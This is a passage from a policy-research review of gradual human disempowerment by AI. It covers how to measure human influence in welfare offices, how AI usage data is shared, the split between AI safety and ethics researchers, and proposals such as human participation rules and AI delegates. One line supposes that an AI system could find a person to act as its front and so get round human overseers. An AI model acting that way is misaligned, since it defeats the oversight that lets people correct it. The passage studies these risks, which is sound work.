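We can learn little from the 1.5 million conversations about how much influence people have as a group, because the study counts conversations rather than people. If severe reality distortion occurs at random, someone who has 300 conversations a year has about a 20% chance of at least one such conversation that year. If the cases are concentrated among a few very troubled users, almost everyone else has none. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

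Their definition also deliberately leaves out whether the world responds to what people want. A citizen who understands a new law, opposes it for their own reasons and writes their own letter to a minister counts as fully empowered, even if the minister ignores the letter. The study's method would also miss a bank replacing its whole lending department with AI, because the staff would no longer have conversations for a classifier to flag. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of harm they measured.

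They do suggest one connection. Before people compete with fully independent AI, they will probably compete with people who work with AI. If those who work with AI win because they are faster, and their work no longer reflects their values, important decisions could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require data on what organisations decide as well as on what their staff type into AI tools.

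### Indicators for one benefits office

Consider a government office that decides 10,000 disability claims a month, with an AI system recommending whether to approve each one. RAND's proposed agency audits would record how often officials override the AI and how long they take. The office could also record who sets the options, how many refusals are reversed on appeal, and how closely decisions follow a change in the rules. Each indicator could mislead in either direction:

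| Indicator | Why influence could be lower than it suggests | Why influence could be higher than it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations overridden | Officials see only the hardest claims | The AI has learned to apply the officials' own standards |
| Time spent on each claim | Officials are waiting for slow software | A good summary saves them reading |
| Share of decisions outside the AI's list of options | Officials choose something almost identical | The law allows only approval or refusal |
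| Share of refusals reversed on appeal | Only the most determined claimants appeal | The original decisions contained few mistakes |
| How far decisions follow a change in the rules | The system would follow an unlawful order just as readily | A court has suspended the new rule |

The override rate can even rise while people lose influence. Suppose officials review all 10,000 claims and override 500 of the AI's recommendations, a rate of 5%. If the office then lets the AI settle 8,000 simple claims alone, and officials override 300 of the remaining 2,000, the rate rises to 15%. But officials now change only 3% of all decisions, down from 5%. The office should therefore divide overrides by all claims, including those the AI settles alone.

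Decision time is most useful for showing when officials can't have read the whole file. A 6,000-word file takes about 25 minutes to read. If officials typically decide in 4 minutes, they must be relying on a summary, and whoever writes it has a large influence on the result. The office should record whether a person or the AI wrote the summary, even when the law allows only two possible decisions.

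A test of responsiveness is the hardest to pass with perfunctory effort. If parliament relaxes the rules so that approvals should rise from 40% to 50%, and they rise to 48%, decisions have followed 80% of the intended change. An AI system might follow the new rules more closely than officials who dislike them. Parliament would then have gained influence and officials would have lost it, so the office must say whose influence it is measuring. To measure the influence of claimants, a third group, it could ask a sample of them whether they knew how to challenge a decision and whether anyone answered.

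The office needs to start recording all this before it introduces the AI.

### Who controls the data

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which products their usage figures cover, how to define the categories and when to change them. Both have given reasons for what they withhold. OpenAI publishes only totals for large groups, adds random noise to protect individuals, and excludes users who say they are under 18 or have opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) states that the figures understate use at work and in education. This undercount matters for measuring human influence, because organisations are where people hand over decisions that affect others.

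Outside researchers have begun to get limited access to usage data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three groups design and run their own studies of Claude use, which it believes were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the groups as a language technology laboratory at Stanford, a psychology laboratory at Oxford, and METR. They still depended on Anthropic's tool for their results, and they received summaries instead of conversations. A news report on the investment site Webull adds that Anthropic carried out privacy and legal reviews, that Imperial College London audited the data sharing, and that the process made the research slower and more expensive.

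### What an independent observatory would need

An observatory would need data from several AI companies, under a law or a binding contract that no single company could end after an unwelcome finding. The data would have to cover business software and coding agents as well as chat. Companies could check a report for privacy breaches within a fixed time, but they should have no power over its conclusions or the observatory's budget.

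An observatory would also need its own archive. *Who's in Charge?* had to use rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. With users' consent, an observatory could keep a sample from every month and reclassify the whole archive whenever its methods changed, so that it could distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in labelling.

People would have to check the classifiers, preferably alongside a model from a different company than the one being studied. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 flagged as severe for reality distortion. Reading 400 of these, chosen at random, would show what share the classifier had flagged correctly, to within about 5 percentage points. Since ordinary users have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations, the conversations would have to come from volunteers,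 who may not be typical users.

Usage data alone would not be enough to study institutions. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, researchers could combine usage with other records only for groups of at least 100 people, so a ministry department with 60 staff would be too small to study this way. Public bodies would have to supply their decision records, and a government could require this whenever one of them buys an AI system. The observatory would also need to follow the same people for years and interview them, because someone who stops objecting to an AI's advice may have come to trust it or may have given up.

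An observatory could begin before any of this exists. *Who's in Charge?* includes its classifier instructions so that others can make comparisons. If OpenAI or Google ran the same instructions on its own conversations and let an outside group check a sample, the results would show whether the patterns found in Claude conversations are common to AI assistants.

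## Combining AI safety, AI ethics, complexity science and social science

Researchers need court records, interviews and histories as well as usage data to learn whether an institution still responds to people. Few technical researchers know how to work with all of these. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were already calling for social scientists in 2019, and at least four fields now study parts of the question of whether institutions still respond to people.

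AI safety researchers bring a concern with irreversible outcomes. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* examines whether people could regain lost influence. AI ethics researchers study harms that are already happening, who suffers them and who has the power to cause them.

Complexity scientists study systems whose parts affect each other. A disturbance in such a system may fade, or it may reinforce itself until the system passes a tipping point. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who work with AI, and reports that fixing one problem at a time often creates others. Social scientists have evidence about how institutions change, including who resists the change and who gains from it.

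### How separate the fields are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched a list of safety or ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant. Using the same terms, they labelled authors "safety", "ethics" or "mixed". Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same field, compared with about half if authors were paired at random.

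The 83.1% figure overstates the gap, because 51% of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report in-group shares of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Those shares are exactly consistent with 83.1% if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author, in which case 83.1% describes only the half of researchers who specialise. But a single matching term could make an author mixed, so many mixed authors may not have much real interest in both fields.

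They also found that the best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so it mostly reflects how any such network depends on a few prolific people. Better evidence that the fields are separate is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors are within five links of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

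In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from laboratories' websites. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without connecting them much, 59 built on both, and 32 attacked the other field.

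Most of the "disengaged" papers may have had another subject, rather than refusing to engage. A paper on making image recognition more reliable, for example, has little reason to discuss discrimination law. A more useful finding for structural risk is that only six of the 163 papers discussed the idea that AI systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

Neither study covers the journals where most political scientists, economists and complexity scientists publish, so the distance to those fields remains unmeasured. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer from a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, in which those doing technical work collaborated across disciplines least. Respondents gave lack of time as the main reason for the shortage of research with human subjects, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had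 planned an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

### What the disputes are about

The best-known dispute is about present and future harm. Ethics researchers argue that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting, and postpones justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar argument: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Safety researchers can reply that nobody can fix an irreversible harm after seeing the evidence. In a frequently cited survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. The risk would be too high to ignore even if the true figure were much lower.

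Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the ethics researchers' argument. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, and people remained more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about public opinion, but ethics researchers are also concerned about effects on grants, laws and researchers' careers, which the experiments did not measure.

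Some safety researchers have the opposite complaint, that ethics papers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without specifying what engineers should change. This objection is fair for some papers but weaker for research on welfare offices or employers, where the right remedy may be a new law or a better appeals process.

Money and social ties worsen these disagreements. At a Stanford workshop in 2023, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety's close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. According to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), she argued that these shared beliefs had helped the field grow, while others there worried that they kept outsiders away. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that "the safety groups have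 money and presence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect funding may be a main cause of the hostility, but did not study this.

Safety researchers use the word "existential" for extinction or an equally permanent loss, but critics often take it to mean that everything else matters less. The word also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because nobody could tell while it was happening whether the loss was permanent. Researchers could avoid much of the argument by asking how hard a particular loss would be to reverse.

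### Do automated welfare decisions weaken citizens' influence?

Each field would turn this question into a different study:

| Field | What losing influence means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | People can no longer take decisions back | Whether staff can still decide claims without the system |
| AI ethics | Claimants cannot understand or challenge decisions | Wrongful refusals and successful challenges, by social group |
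| Complexity science | Complaints no longer lead to corrections | How long errors last, and whether backlogs clear |
| Social science | Power moves to people whom citizens cannot reach | Who can set, soften or overturn a rule |

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that from 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud and wrongly told parents to repay childcare benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A safety researcher might conclude that the public as a whole kept its influence, since it stopped the practice, while an ethics researcher would point out that the families claiming benefits had no effective influence for six years. Both descriptions are accurate because they are about different groups.

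Access to evidence seems to help people who challenge such systems. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) records full access and a successful outcome in the Dutch case, in Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, and in cases from Michigan, Idaho, Arkansas and Oregon. In Indiana, people without such access challenged an automated welfare system and failed, but California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits even though challengers there also lacked access. Victories can also be limited, as in Arkansas, where the state replaced its algorithm for allocating care hours with another tool after the courts ruled against it.

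Complexity science explains how a brief error can do lasting damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 950 appeals a month and can decide 1,000. Worried claimants phone to ask about delays, and every 100 waiting appeals use up the staff time needed for 10 decisions. While there is a backlog, it changes each month as follows:

change in backlog = 950 − (1,000 − 0.1 × backlog)

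The backlog shrinks when it is below 500 and grows when it is above. If a faulty rule produces 400 extra appeals in one month, the office catches up in about a year. If it produces 700, the backlog starts at 650 and reaches about 970 after a year, even if the office corrects the rule at once. A real city might respond by hiring more staff, a kind of balancing feedback that Jedlička finds missing from scenarios of gradual disempowerment.

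Appeals may therefore be a poor safeguard for a large programme. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of American food benefits, treats fairness, accuracy and speed as properties of the whole system instead of relying on rare appeals to secure them. It discusses a lawsuit over Missouri's benefits office. The judge can order the state to make interviews available to applicants, but it is unclear how the state should do so.

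Social scientists would look at who has discretion. In the past, a caseworker could bend a rule for a family in difficulty. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that once programmers have written the rule into software, people can soften it only by redesigning the system. This may help claimants if caseworkers were prejudiced, but claimants can no longer persuade a caseworker to make an exception.

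Researchers can also ask people how much control they feel they have. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made by officials or with AI. Descriptions of AI making government more efficient raised trust but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions mentioned that AI was hard to understand, challenge or abandon. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients distrusted AI decisions more than other people did, and a right of appeal helped only slightly. People can feel in control of an office that ignores them, so their feelings are an imperfect measure of actual control.

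The definitions conflict most when automation makes decisions better. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and 200 of them win on appeal. After automation it wrongly refuses 500, and only 25 win. The number left with a wrong decision falls from 800 to 475, but a wrongly refused person's chance of getting the decision corrected falls from 20% to 5%. Claimants as a group are better off, but each has less power over the office. A researcher who counts only errors will therefore approve of a change that one who counts successful challenges will oppose. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much a say in decisions is worth apart from its results. A joint study should report both the number of people left with a wrong decision and the chance of getting one corrected.

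### Translating structural, systemic and sociotechnical

Researchers and regulators use three similar terms that pick out different risks:

| Term | Test | Does an automated welfare system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Would the harm largely remain if any one actor behaved differently? | Yes, if most offices face the same pressure to automate |
| Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act | Does the risk come from the most capable general-purpose AI models, and could it spread widely through products that use them? | Usually not, though many offices relying on one such model might create one |
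| Sociotechnical harm | Does the harm come from how a technology, its users and an organisation's rules interact? | Yes, if caseworkers accept a wrong result and the claimant cannot challenge it |

The AI Act covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, but under a separate category, "high-risk" systems. A program that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The Act could therefore fail to cover a system that removes caseworkers' discretion as completely as a language model would.

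Each translation also changes who seems responsible. The word "structural" draws attention to pressures that act on everyone. A sociotechnical analysis can name the official who approved the rule, but it may overlook why officials in other cities approved similar ones. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination under safety. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about catastrophic harm.

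### Attempts at joint work

Efforts to combine the fields go back at least to *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which proposed formal ways for people to object before, during and after developers decide which values a system will serve. In *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) argued that only a "sociotechnical approach", which treats the people, organisations and incentives around an AI system as part of what has to be safe, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) brought together alignment researchers, including Krueger, and people who work on democratic deliberation, and found that the two groups wanted many of the same outcomes. But agreeing on aims is relatively easy, and an agenda does not show that the groups can produce results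 together.

A stronger link came from the 2023 Stanford workshop, where Dylan Hadfield-Mennell of MIT presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. If a system optimises only some of the things a person cares about, then under certain assumptions it eventually makes that person much worse off, because it takes resources from whatever it leaves out. Hadfield-Mennell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the system leaves out people. For example, if a welfare office rewards staff only for fast decisions and low fraud, managers will keep cutting the time spent explaining refusals, because it improves neither score, and the claimants who need explanations will lose most. The result assumes that the goals are independent. If explanations also prevented fraud, managers would have a reason to keep some of them. Even so, the result gives safety researchers a reason from their own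 field to care about who takes part.

Bringing people together through conferences has been harder. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI set up an annual meeting for both safety and ethics researchers, but one researcher told Bo and colleagues that its attempts to connect the two fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller noted that its call for papers still put them in separate tracks. Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a technical study look more valid.

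A small Dutch project did better by starting from one system, Avola, a program that helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied a hazard analysis method that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. The researchers asked eight people from the city government, civil society groups and the offices of ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints, to help map how the system worked and who could correct it. The group identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including that claimants could not contest wrongful decisions.

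Eight participants can identify a hazard but cannot show how often it occurs, and neither benefit recipients nor Avola's developers took part. The project still worked better than a shared conference track because each side needed the other. The engineers had a method for tracing failures, and the ombudsmen knew how claimants' complaints went wrong. A funder could look for this mutual need in a proposal by asking what each partner knows that could change the other's conclusions.

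## Telling a workable intervention from a description

A description explains how a problem works, while an intervention is an action that a named actor takes to change an outcome. Researchers from several fields can agree on how an institution is failing without giving anyone a way to fix it. Much of the work on structural risk describes a problem and adds a recommendation at the end.

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a progressive tax on the revenue that AI generates, which a parliament could pass. It also suggests "making institutions more robust to human obsolescence", but that is only a hope, because it doesn't specify who would do what. Mowshowitz found many of the paper's ideas for strengthening human influence too vague.

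Six questions help to tell interventions from descriptions:

1. Who acts? The proposal should name someone with the authority to do it, such as a parliament, a ministry or a company's board.
2. What do they change? It should be a law, a budget, a contract or a product, so that an outsider can check whether it changed.
3. Which step of the argument does it interrupt? A change that leaves all seven steps as likely as before may do good, but it doesn't reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment.
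4. What would people observe within a few years? If nothing would look different by then, nobody could correct the plan in time.
5. Does it survive competition from those who refuse? A rule that ruins whoever obeys it will not last.
6. Would it happen anyway? Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will respond to the problem as it appears, and a grant achieves little if it pays for something they would have done without it.

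### Minimum levels of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux leave their proposed minimum levels of human participation to "policymakers", a term too broad to identify who should act. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the make-up of decision-making groups to the AI risks it helps organisations measure, but this would measure human participation without requiring it.

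In a workable version, a state legislature might require that a caseworker decide every refusal of disability benefits, with at least 20 minutes per case and the power to overrule the AI. Within that one office, this would interrupt step 4 (competition makes delegation hard to refuse). It would also make step 7 (irreversible loss) less likely, because some staff would keep the skills to decide claims. Within two years, an inspector could check whether caseworkers catch mistakes.

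The inspector could plant errors, as in an agency audit. But a commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warned that such a test ignores the pressures that make oversight fail even when staff spot the problem. An official may keep quiet for fear of legal liability, or the office may act too slowly on a correct warning. So the legislature would also have to specify what happens after a caseworker objects.

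Mowshowitz doubts that human overseers would do much good. Overseers may know that the AI makes better decisions than they do, and that they will probably lose their jobs if they argue with it or slow it down. An AI system could also find a person willing to act as its front. A legislature could partly protect caseworkers by forbidding managers to penalise them for overruling the AI, but it couldn't make them understand a case that is too complex for them.

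### Restraining deployment and pausing development

Mowshowitz also makes a more general objection. Many people doubt that governments and companies could agree to pause the development of more capable AI, but he thinks holding back the use of AI would be "a way harder problem" because it would take more restrictive controls in far more places. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. But almost any firm, public office or household can use the finished models, and each has a reason to use them while others hold back.

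This objection is strong against any limit on AI use across a whole economy, but weaker against a rule that a government applies to its own decisions, because a benefits office in Ohio does not lose claimants to an office in Indiana that automates faster. Courts can also enforce some rules without finding out who used AI, for instance by treating an eviction order as void unless a judge has signed it. The judge might still sign without reading, so the power and time to refuse matter as much as the signature.

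A funder should expect a minimum level of human involvement to last much longer in a court than in an army, because a country that requires people to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. A military minimum would probably need an agreement between rivals.

Rules on deployment would still be needed if development paused, because firms could keep handing decisions to existing models.

### An index of human influence

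An index of human influence would combine several measures of how far people can still change what institutions do. A research team can build one, but someone else would have to act on the results. Mowshowitz asked what anyone would do after the measurements in such proposals revealed a problem.

An index does not interrupt any of the seven steps by itself. Competitors have no reason to resist it, because it requires nothing of them. Something like it would probably exist anyway, since the public website *Tracking AI Influence* was set up to gather indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. Those indicators don't measure how much influence people have kept, for the same reasons that usage data is hard to interpret, so a better index could still add something.

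An index can become part of an intervention if someone agrees in advance to act on it. For example, Anthropic's research fund has invited tests of automatic triggers that would extend unemployment insurance payments to people in particular industries or occupations. A parliament could likewise order a welfare office to suspend its AI system if staff missed more than a fifth of planted errors in two audits in a row. The parliament would need only one good measure for this, not an index of the whole society.

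A government that saves money by automating may choose a threshold it will never reach. A parliament could lower this risk by setting the threshold before the office buys the system and by having an independent body do the audits.

Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* suggests another use for measurement. He ranks public awareness among his three preferred interventions, along with AI representatives and retraining by outside firms. He wants AI companies to release models often, demonstrate what the models can do and be open about them, so that people can bargain while they still have power. An index could help with this. But he suspects AI will advance too fast for awareness to help as much as it otherwise would.

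### AI delegates that represent citizens

For delegates, Greenblatt does name an actor and a change. Governments would make AI companies open their models to outside firms that compete to offer loyal delegates. Inspectors could check that the companies provide enough access, or the companies could deposit their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with secure third parties.

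Greenblatt compares this to telecoms, where regulators have separated networks from the services that run on them, and to Chromium, the software that several companies use to build their web browsers. He thinks AI companies could earn roughly as much as before. But they would have to give up terms of service that let them control what customers do, and someone would still have to block help with biological weapons.

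A reader objected that AI companies are powerful because they make large profits and have better models than the public, and that access for retraining changes neither. Another replied that the outside firms could take some of the profit. Greenblatt proposes addressing the gap in quality by having companies release their models more often.

Delegates would mainly interrupt step 5, in which institutions neglect people they no longer need, by helping people notice and challenge that neglect. Whether they would survive competition depends on how a weak delegate fares against a strong one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that weaker AI sellers made much larger concessions to stronger AI buyers. In Anthropic's trading experiment, the average price was $24.18 when the stronger model sold to the weaker one, and $18.63 when the stronger model was on both sides. The items differed, so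 bargaining skill may explain only part of this 30% gap.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two remedies that supporters of AI delegates have suggested: a basic service for everyone, and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. A taxpayer-funded basic service would not need companies' consent. Credentials are more fragile, because a company with a strong agent has little reason to give up easy gains by joining such a market. A law would have to make the company trade on equal terms.

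People with equally powerful AI delegates might still be unequal, because the richest have more to invest. A commenter on Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI and all the AIs debate under fixed rules. The commenter accepted that the government would have to ban competing private AI. That ban would face the problem Mowshowitz describes.

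A government that pays for citizens' delegates might also control them. A critic of Greenblatt's post warned that the government could require every delegate to put the law above its owner's instructions, and then rewrite the law. An independent body, funded for many years at a time, would be a safer provider than a ministry that citizens need to challenge.

Companies will build some AI delegates without charitable funding. In Anthropic's experiment, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, so companies have good reason to develop delegates that shop. They have less reason to build one for someone with little money who wants to challenge a refusal of benefits. Grants could therefore do more for delegates that deal with public offices. Within two years, a funder could see whether more wrongful refusals were being corrected.

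### AI that complements workers

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically relevant. The most direct way is to build AI that makes workers more valuable, which would interrupt step 3, where AI replaces people in almost all roles. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue for this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026).

They compare two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. An "automator" guides almost anyone through each repair, so the airline no longer needs expert mechanics. An "assistant" analyzes the photographs and diagnostic data that a trained mechanic uploads, suggests tests and helps the mechanic learn. Both could keep planes flying, but only the assistant makes a mechanic's training more valuable.

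Their proposals name who could act. Government insurance paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, so Medicare and Medicaid, the main public programmes, could pay for care that nurse practitioners deliver with AI support. Public money has influenced health care in this way before. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for using electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Congress could also change the tax code, which they argue taxes firms that hire people more heavily than firms that automate.

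AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) reports objections by the economist Joshua Gans. One is that skills are valuable partly because they are scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill can help many workers while lowering the pay of those who already had it. Universal schooling did this with literacy, and few people would call schooling bad for workers. Gans also doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues have identified what the market gets wrong. The scarcity objection matters less for human influence, because a researcher doesn't have to decide whose pay should rise to ask whether workers could still stop the work or overrule the AI.

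### The dispute between Douglas and Greenblatt

Greenblatt doubts that this kind of work is worth a funder's money, even for someone worried mainly about gradual disempowerment. He is sceptical of any proposal to make people working with AI generally more productive, because companies already have huge incentives to do that and he thinks it might barely lengthen the period in which people still add value. He says Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, is not a positive development for these concerns.

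Douglas hopes better tools would lengthen that period by letting people do more sooner and delaying the point at which they add nothing. He also suggests records of people working well with AI could help developers build friendlier systems. He calls the work neglected and possibly very useful, but not the most important.

Greenblatt disagrees with Acemoglu and colleagues partly about whether the work would happen anyway. The latter give a reason to think some of it wouldn't. Workers with rare knowledge can often earn more than they would elsewhere, so managers may prefer to make them replaceable even if total output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found firms aiming automation at such well-paid tasks, but their claim that firms neglect pro-worker tools is an informal assessment. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong for tools that raise profits, such as coding assistants,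 and weaker for tools that would give staff more bargaining power.

They also differ on how much anyone can change the course of AI development. Laine, replying to Greenblatt, guessed that culture and path dependence explain closer to 50% than 5% of the race to build independent agents. Path dependence means that early choices affect which later choices are available or affordable. Another commenter thought that at least 99% of AI's value would come from replacing people outright, because a system that automates 90% of a task often earns almost nothing until it can also handle the rare cases. If so, firms will keep paying for full automation however good AI assistants are.

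Evidence on human–AI teams suggests that AI designed to complement people may not survive competition for long. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a review of 74 studies that compared people, AI and human–AI teams on the same task. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds, better AI will shrink the set of tasks on which teams win, and competition will push people out of the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) still calls it an open question whether combining human and AI judgements can beat both on realistic tasks.

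The pattern may partly reflect poor design. Zhu and colleagues found that people in their bargaining game often spoiled the AI's good offers, so they suggest letting the AI act unless the person vetoes the move within a set time. This could preserve more of the gains and still let people stop a bad trade, provided they use the veto.

Developers also have few tests of how well a model works with people. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson have argued for replacing tests that an AI takes alone with "centaur evaluations", which score a person and an AI together. Douglas had asked for benchmarks of this kind, and *CentaurEval* (2025) provides one for programming. It uses purpose-written tasks that the AI models of the time could not finish alone and that people would find very slow without AI, so it is useful for comparing how well different models help a programmer. It doesn't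 measure how common such tasks are at work, and newer models may already be able to finish some of them alone.

Funding another benchmark would therefore influence developers only modestly, and only if they train towards it. Public health insurers could influence developers more, because they can decide what to pay for.

### A comparison with invented figures

Multiplying rough guesses gives an estimate of the share of all structural risk that each project would remove, so we can compare an intervention with a description. Every figure below is invented.

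| | Participation rule | Index of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone adopts the rule or builds the index | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the rule works, or that the index changes a decision | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Share of the risk covered | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that it would not happen anyway | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |

The two results are too close to separate. If each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16.

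The table also overstates the index's result, because it assumes that a changed decision always reduces the risk. If a changed decision works only 3 times in 10, as the rule does, the index's result falls to about 0.0003. To match the rule, the index would then need an 18% chance of changing a decision, which is unlikely for an index with no intended user.

Suppose instead that the researchers measure something for a parliament that must decide whether to renew a contract for an automated welfare system. The chance of changing that decision might be 0.4. A single contract covers less of the risk, perhaps 0.02 instead of 0.05. The result is

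0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0011

which is close to the participation rule again. Descriptive work therefore competes only if it names the decision it could change. A funder should also divide each result by the project's cost. That will often favour measurement, since passing a law usually costs more, but only if the chance of changing a decision is realistic.

### What trials and pilots can teach

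Of the four guesses, the one a pilot can improve most is the chance that an intervention works. Suppose a campaign for the participation rule costs $10 million, and a $1 million pilot would show whether the rule works. Without the pilot, the funder spends $10 million for an expected benefit of 0.0012. With it, the funder pays for the campaign only if the rule works, which has a 3 in 10 chance, so the average cost, including the pilot, falls to $4 million for the same expected benefit. Real pilots sometimes give wrong results, so the saving would be smaller.

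Pilots can also make adoption more likely. In his reply to Greenblatt, Laine argued that governments are more likely to try a new way of coordinating if it has already worked on a large scale. Anthropic's fund favours pilots that can grow quickly, and wants research teams to publish what they learn at key stages instead of waiting for the final result. Speed matters in AI because the system tested in a five-year trial may no longer be in use when the trial ends.

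Researchers could test AI delegates for citizens by offering one to a randomly chosen half of the people whose benefits an office has refused. They would then compare how many wrongful refusals each half gets corrected. A panel of experienced caseworkers would decide which refusals were wrong. Researchers could repeat the trial after the office upgrades its own AI, to see whether any advantage disappears.

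Testing whether an intervention survives competition requires a trial that includes rival firms, not just a single office or firm. Researchers could recruit 60 competing accountancy firms and ask a random half to have a person check every tax return that AI prepares. If those firms made fewer errors and kept their clients over three years, the requirement might survive without a law, but if they lost clients to the other half, it would need one. Firms that volunteer probably care more about checking than most, so a good result would still need to be confirmed in an ordinary market.

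The choice of partner also matters, because a ministry that runs a pilot in its own offices can extend it the following year, while a university with a successful pilot still has to persuade a ministry to adopt it.

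## Using scenarios to choose when and where to act

A pilot shows whether an intervention works under today's conditions, but a law or contract signed in 2027 may have to work under those of 2037. Planners therefore use scenarios, descriptions of different ways the future could develop. A good set of scenarios helps them find actions that would be useful in several futures, even if no scenario comes true in detail.

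### Building scenarios for a slow change

A country might use scenarios to decide how far to let AI settle welfare claims between 2027 and 2040. The planners start by choosing drivers, which are uncertain developments that would change the outcome a lot. Cheaper AI would matter, but almost everyone expects it, so every scenario should assume it. Two better drivers are how fast offices hand decisions to AI and whether claimants and caseworkers organise against it.

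Scenario analysis gives no guidance on how to choose drivers, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A group of only engineers might never think of trade unions. Traditional methods produce two to eight scenarios, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), while scenario network mapping produces 30 to 50 in workshops of about 20 people. Two drivers with two settings each give four scenarios, few enough for a small team to work out in detail.

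Each scenario needs feedback in both directions. Offices that train fewer caseworkers depend more on AI, which gives them less reason to train caseworkers. But wrongful refusals can also lead to lawsuits and strikes, the kind of reaction Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. Leaving out such reactions affects what planners conclude about interventions. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards delay the loss of human capacity but never prevent it, which is a likely result for any model that leaves out resistance. Resistance can also provoke opposition. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. In the welfare case, the bloc could include software suppliers and claimants whose payments now arrive in a day instead of a month.

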